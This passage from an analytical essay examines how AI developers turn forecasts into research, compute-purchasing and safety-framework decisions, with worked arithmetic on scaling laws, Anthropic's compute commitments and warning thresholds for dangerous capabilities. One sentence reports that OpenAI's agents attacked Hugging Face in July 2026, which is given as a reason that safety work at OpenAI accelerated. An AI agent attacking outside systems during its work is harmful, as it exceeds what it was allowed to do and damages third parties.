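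*AI and compute* came out ten months before OpenAI created its capped-profit company, but the founders had been arguing about a for-profit since the summer before it was published. The published analysis therefore can't have started that argument, though it may have grown out of the same calculations. It recommended more government funding for academic AI research, and it also gave OpenAI a public case for raising capital. This looks like conceptual use, and perhaps symbolic use as well.

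### Scaling laws

A trend in compute says how large training runs are likely to get, but not how good the resulting models will be. In January 2020, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI supplied the missing piece in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They measured a model's *loss*, which is how badly it predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in text it hasn't seen. Across a huge range of training runs, the loss fell along a smooth curve called a power law:

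L(C) = (C₀/C)^0.050

Here *C* is the compute used, provided the researchers spend it efficiently, and C₀ is a constant, about 310 million petaflop/s-days. A petaflop/s-day is the work a machine does in a day at 10¹⁵ operations per second. To see what ten times as much compute does to the loss, divide the new value by the old one:

L(10C) / L(C) = 10^(−0.050) ≈ 0.89

Increasing compute tenfold therefore cuts the predicted loss by about 11%, whatever the starting point. The last column below converts the loss into the number of equally likely tokens the model is in effect choosing between.

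| Compute (petaflop/s-days) | Predicted loss | Equivalent number of choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.66 | 14 |
| 10 | 2.37 | 11 |
| 100 | 2.11 | 8 |
| 1,000 | 1.88 | 7 |

These returns are reliable, but halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute, since 2^(1/0.05) is 2²⁰. Kaplan and his colleagues pointed out that the curve must flatten eventually, because no model can predict text perfectly.

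OpenAI published GPT-3 four months later. It had 175 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), over 100 times as many as GPT-2, and its loss was close to the curve the scaling laws predicted. Several of the researchers who developed the scaling laws left OpenAI to found Anthropic in 2021. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic wrote that this team had led the effort to train GPT-3, which the scaling laws had partly justified.

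This is good evidence because the forecasters were describing their own decision. But they were recalling it three years later, in a way that makes them look good, and OpenAI was already building larger language models before it had the scaling laws. The proposal used to get compute for GPT-3 would show how much the scaling laws contributed to the decision, but OpenAI hasn't published it.

A later correction to the scaling laws visibly changed a research decision at DeepMind. Kaplan and his colleagues had advised that a developer with ten times the compute should make its model more than five times larger but use less than twice as much data. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that model and data should grow at about the same rate, or roughly threefold each in this case. They predicted that the compute used to train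 DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model, Gopher, would have produced better results with a model a quarter of the size and over four times as much text. They trained that smaller model, Chinchilla, and it beat Gopher on most tests.

DeepMind had built Gopher without this prediction, and the prediction then led its researchers to build Chinchilla differently. They built Chinchilla partly to test the prediction, so it was a smaller commitment than a flagship product. The episode also shows how a flawed forecast can misdirect research. For two years, developers had good reason to believe that their models should be bigger, when many needed more data instead.

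### Predicting GPT-4

OpenAI went further with GPT-4. Its technical report, published in March 2023, describes how researchers trained small models with the same methods, none of which used more than one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and fitted this curve to their losses:

L(C) = aC^b + c

The constant *c* is the loss that no amount of compute would remove. Because *b* is negative, the rest of the loss shrinks as compute grows. The curve accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on internal OpenAI code that the model hadn't trained on.

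That is hard because the effect of a small error in the exponent grows over such a wide range. Suppose the loss followed Kaplan's simpler formula and the researchers estimated the exponent as 0.045 instead of 0.050. After a 10,000-fold increase in compute, their predicted loss would be about 5% too high. That error is nearly half the reduction in loss from a tenfold increase in compute.

OpenAI made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training run began, so it can't be why OpenAI started training the model. The method may still have affected earlier research choices. The GPT-4 Technical Report explains that repeated tuning isn't practical on a run this large, so OpenAI developed training methods that behave predictably from small models to large ones. Researchers could then test an idea on small models, with little compute, and drop it if the predicted large-scale performance was poor. The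 public can't tell which ideas OpenAI dropped this way, because OpenAI deliberately left the model's design and the amount of compute used out of the report.

Loss is also an average over a lot of text, but developers need to know what a model will be able to do. OpenAI used models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute to predict how often GPT-4 would solve problems from a set of Python programming exercises. It left out the 15 hardest problems and divided the rest into six groups by difficulty. The predictions were fairly good except for the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

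OpenAI couldn't predict some of GPT-4's abilities at all. The hindsight neglect test asks whether a bet was worth making given the odds, regardless of whether it won. Larger models had been doing worse on this test, so people would have expected from the trend that GPT-4 would do badly, but it got almost every question right. Safety teams have to worry about such surprises because an accurate prediction of loss wouldn't have revealed when a model would become able to, say, plan a cyberattack.

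### Anthropic's three scenarios

Anthropic took that uncertainty as the starting point for its safety research. *Core Views on AI Safety* forecasts that the compute used to train the largest models might grow 1,000-fold in five years, which by Kaplan's formula would cut the loss by about 29%. But Anthropic didn't claim to know how hard it would be to make the resulting models safe, so it planned for three scenarios.

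In the optimistic scenario, known techniques such as training on human feedback are already largely enough to keep AI aligned, meaning that it does what people intend. Anthropic's research would then mostly speed up beneficial uses, and it might turn to studying misuse and the effects of automation. In the intermediate scenario, a catastrophe is possible, but a lot of scientific work can prevent it. If the problem is at the easier end, Anthropic expects to make progress by improving its existing training methods. At the harder end, the best hope may be interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. In the pessimistic scenario, nobody can make very advanced AI safe, and Anthropic's job is to find evidence of this and persuade the world to stop developing it.

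Anthropic gave no probabilities, and it didn't say how many people or how much compute each scenario should get. The logic doesn't depend on which scenario is likeliest, though:

expected benefit of a project = sum over scenarios of (probability of scenario × benefit in that scenario)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that Anthropic gave the optimistic scenario a 60% chance and the intermediate one 30%, and that an interpretability project was worth 1 unit in the first and 10 in the second. The intermediate scenario would contribute 3 units of expected value and the optimistic one 0.6, so Anthropic should plan mainly for the intermediate scenario even though it thinks that scenario is half as likely. Some projects, such as looking for deception in current models, also help show which scenario is real. Anthropic added that signs of a pessimistic scenario could be sudden and hard to spot, so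 it should assume that it might be in one until it had good evidence otherwise.

This is a sensible way to use scenarios, but I wouldn't call it evidence that scenarios changed Anthropic's research. Its staff were working on interpretability and human feedback before *Core Views* came out, and some had done so at OpenAI. The essay may describe projects they wanted to pursue anyway. We would learn more if Anthropic named a project it had expanded or closed because one scenario came to look more likely.

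Another argument in the essay has lasted longer. Anthropic said that good safety research needs close contact with frontier models, and gave this as one of its reasons for building them. In 2026, it used the same argument to explain why its Institute should study AI's effects on society from inside the company. The argument may well be correct, but it also serves Anthropic's commercial interests, since the company sells frontier models.

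### Google DeepMind's planning assumptions

In Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Rohin Shah, Alex Irpan and colleagues set out five assumptions about the future and explained how each one affects their choice of safety research.

| Assumption | What it implies for research |
|---|---|
| Developers will keep using roughly the current methods | Work on safeguards that fit today's kind of model |
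| AI won't stop improving when it reaches human level | Find ways for people to supervise AI that is better than they are, with help from other AI |
| Nobody knows the timeline, and powerful AI by 2030 is plausible | Prefer safeguards that developers could put in place quickly |
| AI may speed up AI research | Have AI help with safety research, so that it can keep pace |
| Capabilities won't jump suddenly relative to the compute and research effort that go in | Test safeguards on each generation of models and fix them before the next |

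The last two assumptions are compatible because "no sudden jumps" describes progress relative to inputs such as research effort, rather than over calendar time. If AI multiplied research effort by ten, a year's normal progress might take about five weeks. Capabilities would still pass through every intermediate level, but the people testing safeguards would have five weeks to do a year's work. The plan therefore relies on AI speeding up safety research by about as much as it speeds up the rest of AI research.

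Uncertain timelines also rule out some research or make it less attractive. A theory of alignment that needs 20 years of mathematics could arrive too late, even if it is excellent. This is why Google DeepMind prefers methods that fit current models, though someone who expected AGI in 2060 could reasonably choose differently.

The paper doesn't show that Google DeepMind made its choices in this order. Researchers had been studying how AI could help people supervise AI since at least 2018. The paper would be stronger evidence that forecasts influenced the company's research if it listed the projects Google DeepMind had turned down and the reasons. Still, because the assumptions are in writing, outsiders can ask what the company will change if one of them turns out to be wrong. Much of the plan would need rewriting if a new kind of AI replaced current methods, or if capabilities did jump.

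### OpenAI's Superalignment team

OpenAI made a bolder attempt to build safety research around a forecast. In July 2023, Sutskever and Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment, announced a team called Superalignment. They wrote that superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans, could arrive before the end of the decade. The usual way of aligning a model relies on people judging its answers, but people wouldn't be able to judge the work of a system much smarter than they are. The team gave itself four years to solve the core technical problems.

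OpenAI planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human one, then use a lot of compute to have it do most of the alignment work. In July 2023, it pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by then to this effort, spread over four years.

The forecast affected what the team studied. Its best-known paper, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), is about whether a weak supervisor can train a stronger model, as humans would have to do with superintelligence. Few people would run this experiment unless they expected AI to become more capable than its supervisors. The researchers trained GPT-4 on answers, including wrong ones, from a model about as capable as GPT-2. With some extra techniques, GPT-4 reached roughly the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks, which is much better than its supervisor but worse than GPT-4 can do.

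OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had in July 2023, so the pledge would become a smaller share of the total as its compute grew. If OpenAI's compute had doubled every year, the pledged amount would have been 10% of the total a year later and just over 1% by the deadline. It was also unclear whether the team would get the whole 20% each year or a quarter of it each year.

The team lasted ten months. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote publicly that his team had at times struggled to get compute and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune, citing people familiar with the team, reported that the team never received the promised 20% and that OpenAI repeatedly turned down its requests for GPUs.

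OpenAI therefore used the forecast to set a research goal, but the forecast wasn't enough to protect the research budget. Nothing suggests that OpenAI had come to expect superintelligence later. A developer can believe a forecast and still give the compute to products, particularly when rivals are close behind. It's also unclear how much new research the forecast led to, because Leike already had an alignment team and many of its members would probably have stayed in the field. The best way to check would be to compare the compute that alignment research received before and after July 2023, but OpenAI hasn't published either figure.

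### An automated researcher by March 2028

OpenAI soon returned to the idea of an automated researcher, this time for AI research in general. In October 2025, Altman posted on X that OpenAI had "internal goals" of having an automated AI research intern, running on hundreds of thousands of GPUs, by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. He added that the company might "totally fail" (reproduced in Kellogg, 2025, *Bluesky Thread*).

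The Decoder described this statement as a plan, while The Information called it a "very specific prediction" by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. The difference affects how to judge the statement once the date arrives. If a forecaster gives something a 30% chance and it doesn't happen, the forecast may still have been good. A company that misses its goal has failed to do what it intended, though it may have chosen an unlikely date on purpose to make people work harder.

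On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached the intern goal "according to our measurements". It defined a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It didn't say how often the system has to succeed, and it cited no outside check of its claim.

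OpenAI's measurements are informative but don't settle the claim. OpenAI had an AI classifier judge whether agents had done what researchers asked, and excluded uncertain cases. Success rates generally rose from January to July, but over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Researchers were also running more experiments than ever, which OpenAI partly attributed to having more compute.

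The most quoted figure is that OpenAI's agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour. Fortune (2026) misread this as more than three days of research *output*, but OpenAI had measured how long the agents ran, not how much useful research they produced. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the figure doesn't show how many researchers the agents could replace.

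A second report in November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), made the claim look weaker. In October, a month after the goal had supposedly been met, agents working alone still failed most four-to-eight-hour tasks. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 35% of the time at launching them. OpenAI's claim could still be true under its own definition, since an intern may need help most of the time, but someone who read the goal in 2025 could just as reasonably have expected more.

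According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, OpenAI's staff credited humans with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, although one pre-training specialist said an AI agent had suggested important ones. Having good ideas will matter much more for the 2028 goal.

It is unclear whether the dated goal changed what OpenAI researches. *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) puts the automated researcher first among the company's three main goals, and the company now tracks its progress in detail. But OpenAI also sells coding agents, so it would have improved them without any research goal. To show that the goal made a difference, OpenAI would have to name compute or staff that it moved to automated research and say what they would otherwise have worked on. It has described one such shift in safety research,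 where documented work grew by 77% from January to September 2026. That growth sped up after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, which suggests that the incident influenced it more than any forecast did.

OpenAI could turn the 2028 goal into a forecast by publishing a probability, the compute it assumes, and a test that someone else will run. The compute assumption matters because OpenAI can influence the result. Sarma and colleagues count this as a problem with forecasting AI, since forecasts can shape the future they predict. A forecast conditional on a given amount of compute would at least separate what OpenAI expects from what it has decided to pay for.

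OpenAI would also need to define what it is predicting. In a 2025 post, Altman promised a "true automated AI researcher", which The Decoder took to mean a fully autonomous system that could run its own research projects. By June 2026, Altman and Pachocki wrote only that AI systems "may" be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028, alongside its human researchers. OpenAI could achieve that and still be far from building a fully autonomous researcher.

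## How does a forecast become an order for computing power?

A developer ordering computing power needs a revenue forecast even more than a timeline for AI capabilities, because it must pay for a data centre whether or not customers have started paying for what the models can do. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has explained this problem in unusual detail, and the company's 2026 accounts show how his forecast turned out.

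### What Amodei expected, and what he ordered

In February 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Dario Amodei why Anthropic wasn't buying far more compute if it expected very powerful AI so soon (*Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*). Amodei calls that AI a "country of geniuses in a data center", meaning a huge number of copies of a model that matches Nobel Prize winners intellectually and can do any work people do on a computer. According to the headline of Quiroz-Gutierrez's *‘Country of geniuses in a data center’* (2026), he compares each AI cluster to 50 million Nobel Prize winners.

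Amodei was about 90% sure that such AI would exist within ten years. He had a hunch, "more like a 50/50 thing", that it would take only one to three. He was much less sure when it would earn money. Trillions of dollars in revenue might follow a year or two after the technology. He could imagine a delay of five years but doubted it. If AI invented a cure for a disease, patients would still have to wait for clinical trials, factories and regulators. Large companies take months to approve even a coding tool that any programmer can start using at once.

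Anthropic had to decide how much compute to have in 2027, because building or reserving a data centre takes a year or two. Its revenue had grown about tenfold a year, and by January 2026 it was earning at a rate of roughly $10 billion a year. Its actual revenue for 2025 was $4.59 billion, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months*. Two more years of tenfold growth would bring the annual rate to $100 billion at the end of 2026 and $1 trillion at the end of 2027.

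Amodei said that part of him wondered whether this would happen, but that he couldn't buy compute on the assumption that it would. Spending $1 trillion a year on five-year contracts would commit Anthropic to $5 trillion. If revenue grew fivefold a year instead of tenfold, it would reach $250 billion by the end of 2027. If the tenfold growth came a year late, revenue would reach $100 billion by then, and Anthropic would be about $900 billion a year short. The company would go bankrupt even if its forecast proved right for the rest of the contract.

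He also said that revenue of $800 billion would be low enough to bankrupt him, but this is true only if Anthropic spends all its expected revenue on compute. In a simplified model he gave later in the interview, $100 billion of compute supports $150 billion of revenue. At that ratio, Anthropic would need $667 billion of compute to earn $1 trillion, and revenue of $800 billion would still cover it. The fivefold case is a better argument for caution.

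Amodei therefore planned for revenue in the hundreds of billions. He accepted that Anthropic might have to turn customers away if demand grew faster, or lose money if it grew more slowly.

### Patel's objection

Patel said he would happily buy $5 trillion of compute to run a real country of geniuses. If drug companies were slow to hire the geniuses, he said, the geniuses could start their own companies, or Anthropic could have them do AI research. He thought Amodei's caution made sense for someone who believed AI worth trillions was still ten years away.

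Amodei replied that he expected a company to gain only modestly more from $1 trillion of compute a year than from $300 billion, because the returns to research compute diminish, as the scaling laws imply. Patel answered that the gain would be large if a competitor was buying a trillion. Amodei conceded that there would be some gain, but said the competitor might go bankrupt first. He added that nobody could produce $10 trillion of compute by mid-2027.

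He also argued that the AI industry as a whole was already building what Patel had in mind. He estimated that it would add 10 to 15 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2026 and that the figure would roughly triple each year, reaching about 300 gigawatts in 2029. At $10 billion to $15 billion per gigawatt per year, that would cost $3 trillion to $4.5 trillion a year. However, this total depends on developers placing the orders, and the industry might fall short if all of them were as careful as Amodei.

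Patel's point about research is harder to dismiss, because AI researchers could use a data centre that had no customers. But Amodei worried that Anthropic would run out of cash before the research paid off financially.

### The newsvendor rule

Economists call this the newsvendor problem. A newspaper seller has to order copies before knowing how many customers will come, and can't return the ones left over. The seller should order another copy only if:

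chance of selling it > loss if unsold / (loss if unsold + profit if sold)

If a copy costs $1 and sells for $1.50, the seller loses $1 on an unsold copy and makes 50 cents on a sold one. To break even on average, the seller needs at least a 1/1.5, or two-thirds, chance of selling the copy. In Amodei's simplified model, a dollar of compute likewise brings in $1.50 of revenue if there is demand for it.

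To see what this implies for a large order, suppose revenue will be either $250 billion or $1,000 billion, the results of his fivefold and tenfold growth. This calculation is illustrative, is not Anthropic's own, and ignores every cost except compute.

| Compute ordered | Profit if revenue is low | Profit if revenue is high |
|---|---|---|
| $167 billion, enough for low revenue | $83 billion | $83 billion |
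| $667 billion, enough for high revenue | −$417 billion | $333 billion |

Compared with the small order, the large one earns $250 billion more if revenue is high and $500 billion less if it is low. If *p* is the chance of high revenue, the large order is better when:

250*p* > 500(1 − *p*), so *p* > 2/3

This explains how Amodei could expect a "country of geniuses" soon and still order computing power cautiously. Suppose he saw a 50% chance that the technology would arrive in time, and a 50% chance that revenue would follow quickly if it did. The chance of high revenue by that route would be 25%. Even if he were certain that the technology would arrive in time, the chance would be 50%, still below two thirds.

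Bankruptcy raises the bar further. A company that fails loses its future profits as well as this year's money. If those future profits are worth *V* billion dollars, ordering too much costs 500 + *V*, and the condition becomes:

*p* > (500 + *V*) / (750 + *V*)

Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) puts Anthropic's value at about $1.02 trillion at the top of the price range for its November share offering. With *V* at 1,000, the large order needs an 86% chance of high revenue. Other changes to the example can raise or lower this threshold.

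| Change to the example | Chance of high revenue needed |
|---|---|
| None | 67% |
| Ordering too much destroys a business worth $1,000 billion | 86% |
| The company can buy the missing compute late, for 30% more | 77% |
| Spare compute is worth 50 cents on the dollar for other work | 50% |
| Ordering too little costs the company a lead over rivals worth $500 billion | 40% |

Two executives with the same forecast could therefore place very different orders, and both could be right for their own company.

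### Developers that fear ordering too little

Sundar Pichai, who runs Google and Alphabet, told investors in July 2024 that the risk of underinvesting in AI was dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting. He reasoned that Google could use any spare capacity in its other businesses. Its search engine, YouTube and cloud business all need computers, so a data centre built too early would probably not go unused for long.

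Mark Zuckerberg made a similar argument for Meta in September 2025. He said that if superintelligence was possible in three years but Meta had built for it to arrive in five, the company would be out of position for the most important new technology. He thought this was a greater risk than misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars. In October he told investors that if superintelligence took longer, Meta would use the extra compute in its existing business and, at worst, would build more slowly for a while.

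Alphabet and Meta can pay for a mistake out of their advertising income. In early 2026, Alphabet planned to spend up to $185 billion that year on data centres and other capital projects, and Meta up to $135 billion (Ma, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution*). In the example above, both would have a low bar for ordering compute because spare compute is worth something to them and a bad year wouldn't bankrupt them. Anthropic earns nearly all its money from AI, so it has less other income to cover a mistake.

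OpenAI is harder to explain this way. It has no older business to support it, yet in November 2025 Sam Altman put its commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. He argued that too little compute was a more likely and more serious risk for OpenAI than too much. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei suggests OpenAI doesn't "really understand the risks they're taking"*, OpenAI announced partnerships for over 30 gigawatts in 2025, while Anthropic was reportedly planning at least 10 gigawatts over several years. At Amodei's estimate of the cost per gigawatt, 30 gigawatts would cost at least $300 billion a year. OpenAI's 2025 revenue was $13.07 billion, according to a leaked financial statement described in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. That revenue would have to grow more than twentyfold to pay for the compute alone.

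Amodei said that some competitors seemed not to have "written down the spreadsheet", which The Decoder took as a criticism of OpenAI. He didn't name anyone, and he has an interest in making rivals look reckless. OpenAI may value leading the field more highly, or expect to renegotiate if demand is lower than expected. The Decoder notes that much about OpenAI's deals is unclear, so the announced gigawatts may overstate what the company has to pay for.

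### What happened at Anthropic

Anthropic was already running short of compute when Amodei gave the interview. In December 2025, he had told a conference that the "cone of uncertainty" around how much it would need was so wide that "it's hard to avoid making a mistake." The Indian Express' *Anthropic is racing to obtain the AI boom’s most vital resource* reports that Anthropic limited free use of its products and raised some prices because it couldn't meet demand for Claude Code, its coding tool.

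Demand then grew much faster than planned. In May, Amodei said that revenue and usage had grown at an annualised rate of about 80-fold in the first quarter of 2026, while Anthropic had planned for tenfold growth a year. The 80-fold figure is what the quarter's growth would amount to if it continued for a year, though Ojha, in *Anthropic's Compute Speedrun*, gives it as growth over the previous year. At that rate, usage roughly tripled in three months (3⁴ = 81). At the planned rate, it would have risen by only 78%, so demand ended the quarter about 70% above plan.

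Growth then slowed, but revenue stayed high. Anthropic took in about $4.7 billion in the first quarter, $11.6 billion in the second and $17.0 billion in the third. The third-quarter figure comes to $68 billion a year, while steady tenfold growth from January would have reached only about $42 billion by mid-August, the middle of that quarter. If revenue grows as fast in the fourth quarter as it did in the third, it will reach about $100 billion a year, in line with tenfold growth. That would match Amodei's high case for 2026, although his trillion-dollar order also depended on growth in 2027.

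The third quarter also shows the cost of ordering too little compute. Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million. The company attributed the loss mainly to $5.0 billion of compute on short-term contracts and a $2.0 billion charge for matching donations (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). It said the short-term compute cost "significantly more" than compute on multi-year contracts, but didn't say by how much. If the premium was 30%, as in the example, ordering that compute in advance would have saved about $1.2 billion, not counting the business lost by turning customers away.

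Amodei may still have ordered sensibly in the circumstances. He had said that Anthropic might end up short, and a shortage that costs a few billion dollars is much better than bankruptcy. But he underestimated how likely a shortage was. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* reports that demand for two of Anthropic's products, Claude Code and Cowork, surprised the company.

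### The orders that followed

Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026) reports that in April Anthropic committed more than $100 billion over ten years for up to 5 gigawatts of computing capacity from Amazon. By November, according to The Indian Express, it had also committed $121.3 billion to Google, $120.5 billion to SpaceX and $44.9 billion to Microsoft, plus tens of billions to smaller suppliers. Anthropic expected to have more than 3.5 gigawatts in 2026 and aimed to double that in 2027. It originally wanted sites of more than 200 megawatts, but became willing to consider ones as small as 50. A data centre project in upstate New York couldn't find enough electricians because the Buffalo Bills were building a stadium nearby, so it brought in workers from other areas at extra cost.

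On 10 November, Anthropic put its total commitments through 2045 at $900.9 billion. Observer reports that $70.7 billion of this is due in the year to September 2027, slightly more than four times Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), $451.6 billion is due before the end of 2030, which leaves an average of about $117 billion a year from October 2027 through 2030. The total excludes $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic might pay under arrangements without a fixed price, according to The National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1*.

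Many of these bills are fixed, but revenue isn't, because customers can leave at any time, as the headline of Kahn's *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026) points out. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* cites a Reuters report that about 80% of an earlier total of $518 billion was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. Slowing growth makes this more worrying. Revenue rose 47% in the third quarter, or about 4.6-fold at an annual rate, slightly below the fivefold growth that Amodei said would ruin a company that had bought enough computing power for tenfold growth.

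Anthropic has some protection, though, because either side can cancel the SpaceX contracts with 90 days' notice once their initial periods end in January and March 2027. IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres* gives the expected cost at full delivery as $3.1 billion a month, so Anthropic could leave after paying about $9 billion for the notice period, rather than the whole $120.5 billion. But SpaceX could withdraw the compute with the same notice.

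Suppliers have also taken on part of the risk. If Anthropic misses payments on one $63 billion chip deal, the chipmaker Broadcom could owe lenders up to about $43 billion, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments*. Epoch AI describes similar support from Google for some of Anthropic's data centres, and concludes that financing probably won't limit frontier compute in the near future. These guarantees let Anthropic order more than its own finances would support, but they don't make the revenue more likely to arrive. Anthropic also had $146.6 billion of its own in cash, short-term investments and credit lines at the end of September, and the November share offering and a private sale to business partners were to bring in about $85 billion more.

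Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said on 18 November that Anthropic had told him it would most likely want another 10 gigawatts of compute from his company. IBTimes UK stresses that this isn't a confirmed order, and Musk benefits if investors believe it. If Anthropic bought 10 gigawatts at the price Amodei gave Patel, its costs would rise by $100 billion to $150 billion a year.

### Does spending reveal what leaders believe about timelines?

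Patel assumed that a leader who really expected a country of geniuses would buy as much compute as possible. If that were right, outsiders could ignore what executives say about AGI and look at how much compute they order. This would be a useful check because data centres cost far more than public statements.

The size of an order mostly reflects how much a company expects to earn and how large a mistake it can survive. A developer that expects genius-level AI in 2027 but slow adoption by customers might order the same amount as one that expects ordinary software growth and no genius-level AI. Zuckerberg used a timeline to argue for building early, but Meta's advertising business makes that less risky for him than it would be for Amodei.

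Anthropic's commitments don't imply that it expects trillions in revenue soon. It owes an average of $117 billion a year from late 2027 to 2030, less than the $167 billion order for the low case in the example. At $1.50 of revenue per dollar of compute, that spending would support about $176 billion of revenue a year. Anthropic's revenue was already running at $68 billion a year, so someone who thought AI would never match a Nobel Prize winner could still consider the commitments a reasonable bet.

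The timing of the orders also suggests that demand drove them more than any forecast of when advanced AI would arrive did. Amodei already expected a "country of geniuses" within a few years when he was ordering cautiously. The Indian Express, citing 14 people with knowledge of Anthropic, its investors and the industry, attributes the rush of deals to the compute shortage. In September 2026 Amodei called for the industry to improve AI more slowly, but Anthropic kept adding capacity. A company could want both slower progress and more compute, because most of its customers' needs are unrelated to training the next model.

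How a developer divides its compute may reveal more than how much it buys. Amodei's simplified model gave half to serving customers and half to research, though he said that demand would determine the actual split. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates that serving paying customers took at most 27% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026, while training, research and internal use took at least 66%. Anthropic said that it had consistently had more demand than compute and that it runs all its compute as one shared resource, so it apparently chose to keep compute for research when it could have sold more of it.

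Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as a plan to have AI improve AI and a warning that Anthropic will lose to rivals if it fails. Giving up revenue to do more research fits that plan, which is some evidence that Anthropic's leaders expect powerful AI soon, but ordinary competition would require the same choice. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that over 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, so the company has to keep training new ones whether its leaders expect powerful AI in 2027 or in 2040.

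## How do safety frameworks build forecasts into training and release decisions?

At its simplest, a safety framework is a company's promise that if a model reaches a stated level of dangerous ability, called a capability threshold, the company won't release it or train it further until certain protections are in place. Protections can take months to build, so a company that makes no forecasts and only reacts to test results will often have them ready too late.

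Anthropic's experience gives some idea of how long safeguards take to prepare. In October 2024, the company published its plans for safeguards called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), according to the log of policy changes on its website (Anthropic, 2026). These safeguards make a model harder to steal and harder to use for making chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic had started building them before it published the plans, and it switched them on seven months after publication, in May 2025. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic expected ASL-3 security to require 5–10% of its employees to work on security or closely related tasks. No developer can hire that many specialists in the time between a worrying test result and a planned release.

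The company therefore has to predict how much its models will improve before the next test, and whether it can finish the safeguards before a model becomes dangerous.

### How early a warning has to come

Suppose a developer measures an ability that doubles every *D* months and needs *L* months to prepare safeguards. It should start work when its models reach this level:

warning level = dangerous level × 2^(−L/D)

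If the safeguards take eight months to build and the ability doubles every four months, the ability will double twice before they are ready. The warning level must therefore be a quarter of the dangerous level. In January 2026, METR estimated that time horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024. At that rate, the ability would double about 2.7 times in eight months, so the warning level would have to be 15% of the dangerous level.

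This assumes the company notices at once when a model reaches the warning level. In practice it finds out at the next test, so it has to add the time between tests to *L*.

| Gap between tests | Warning level if ability doubles every 4 months | Warning level if it doubles every 89 days |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 15% |
| 3 months | 15% | 7% |
| 6 months | 9% | 4% |

A company that considers a 40-hour time horizon dangerous and tests every six months should start preparing when its models reach a horizon of about 3.5 hours in the slower case, or 1.5 hours in the faster one. Many people in the company would find it strange to start then, because the models would still look harmless.

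Measurement error makes the warning level harder to set. With continuous testing and a four-month doubling time, the warning level in this example would be 10 hours. Claude Opus 4.6, with its measured horizon of 12 hours, would have set off the warning. But that measurement was so uncertain that the model could have been below the warning level or already past the dangerous one. A cautious company would set the warning level lower. That would cause more false alarms, and staff who have built safeguards for several dangers that never arrived may take the next warning less seriously.

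Anthropic's 2025 policy included a warning level for AI that automates AI research. The thresholds for that ability were hard to test directly, so the company watched for a checkpoint that was easier to test, the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. By the time a model reached that checkpoint, Anthropic aimed to have ASL-3 security in place or nearly in place, and it would begin testing for the full thresholds.

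### What developers promised, and what they dropped

The first versions of the three best-known frameworks set numerical rules for when to test, and all three used *effective compute*. This measure converts better algorithms into the extra computing power that would have improved a model by the same amount.

| Developer | First rule for testing | Later rule |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months (2023) | A public report on risks every three to six months, with extra analyses for significantly more capable models (2026) |
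| OpenAI | Every twofold increase in effective compute, or a major algorithmic breakthrough (2023) | Before releasing a new frontier model or making a significant change to an existing one (2025) |
| Google DeepMind | Every sixfold increase in effective compute, and every three months of fine-tuning (2024) | Regularly, and when a model seems exceptionally better than earlier ones (2025) |

All three companies came to rely less on numbers and more on judgement. Anthropic has explained its reasons in the most detail. Its original policy called for a buffer, meaning that its tests should give warning while a model would still need six times as much effective compute to become dangerous.

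How much warning this gave depends on how fast effective compute grows. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has an illustrative baseline of ninefold growth a year, and at that rate a sixfold buffer lasts almost ten months:

12 × log(6) / log(9) ≈ 9.8 months

If tests were three months apart and a model passed the warning level just after one, the company would have nearly seven months to prepare after the next test. ASL-3 took about that long to go from published plan to activation. If AI doubled the rate of progress, which in Anthropic's example means 81-fold growth a year, the whole buffer would last less than five months, leaving under two months after the next test.

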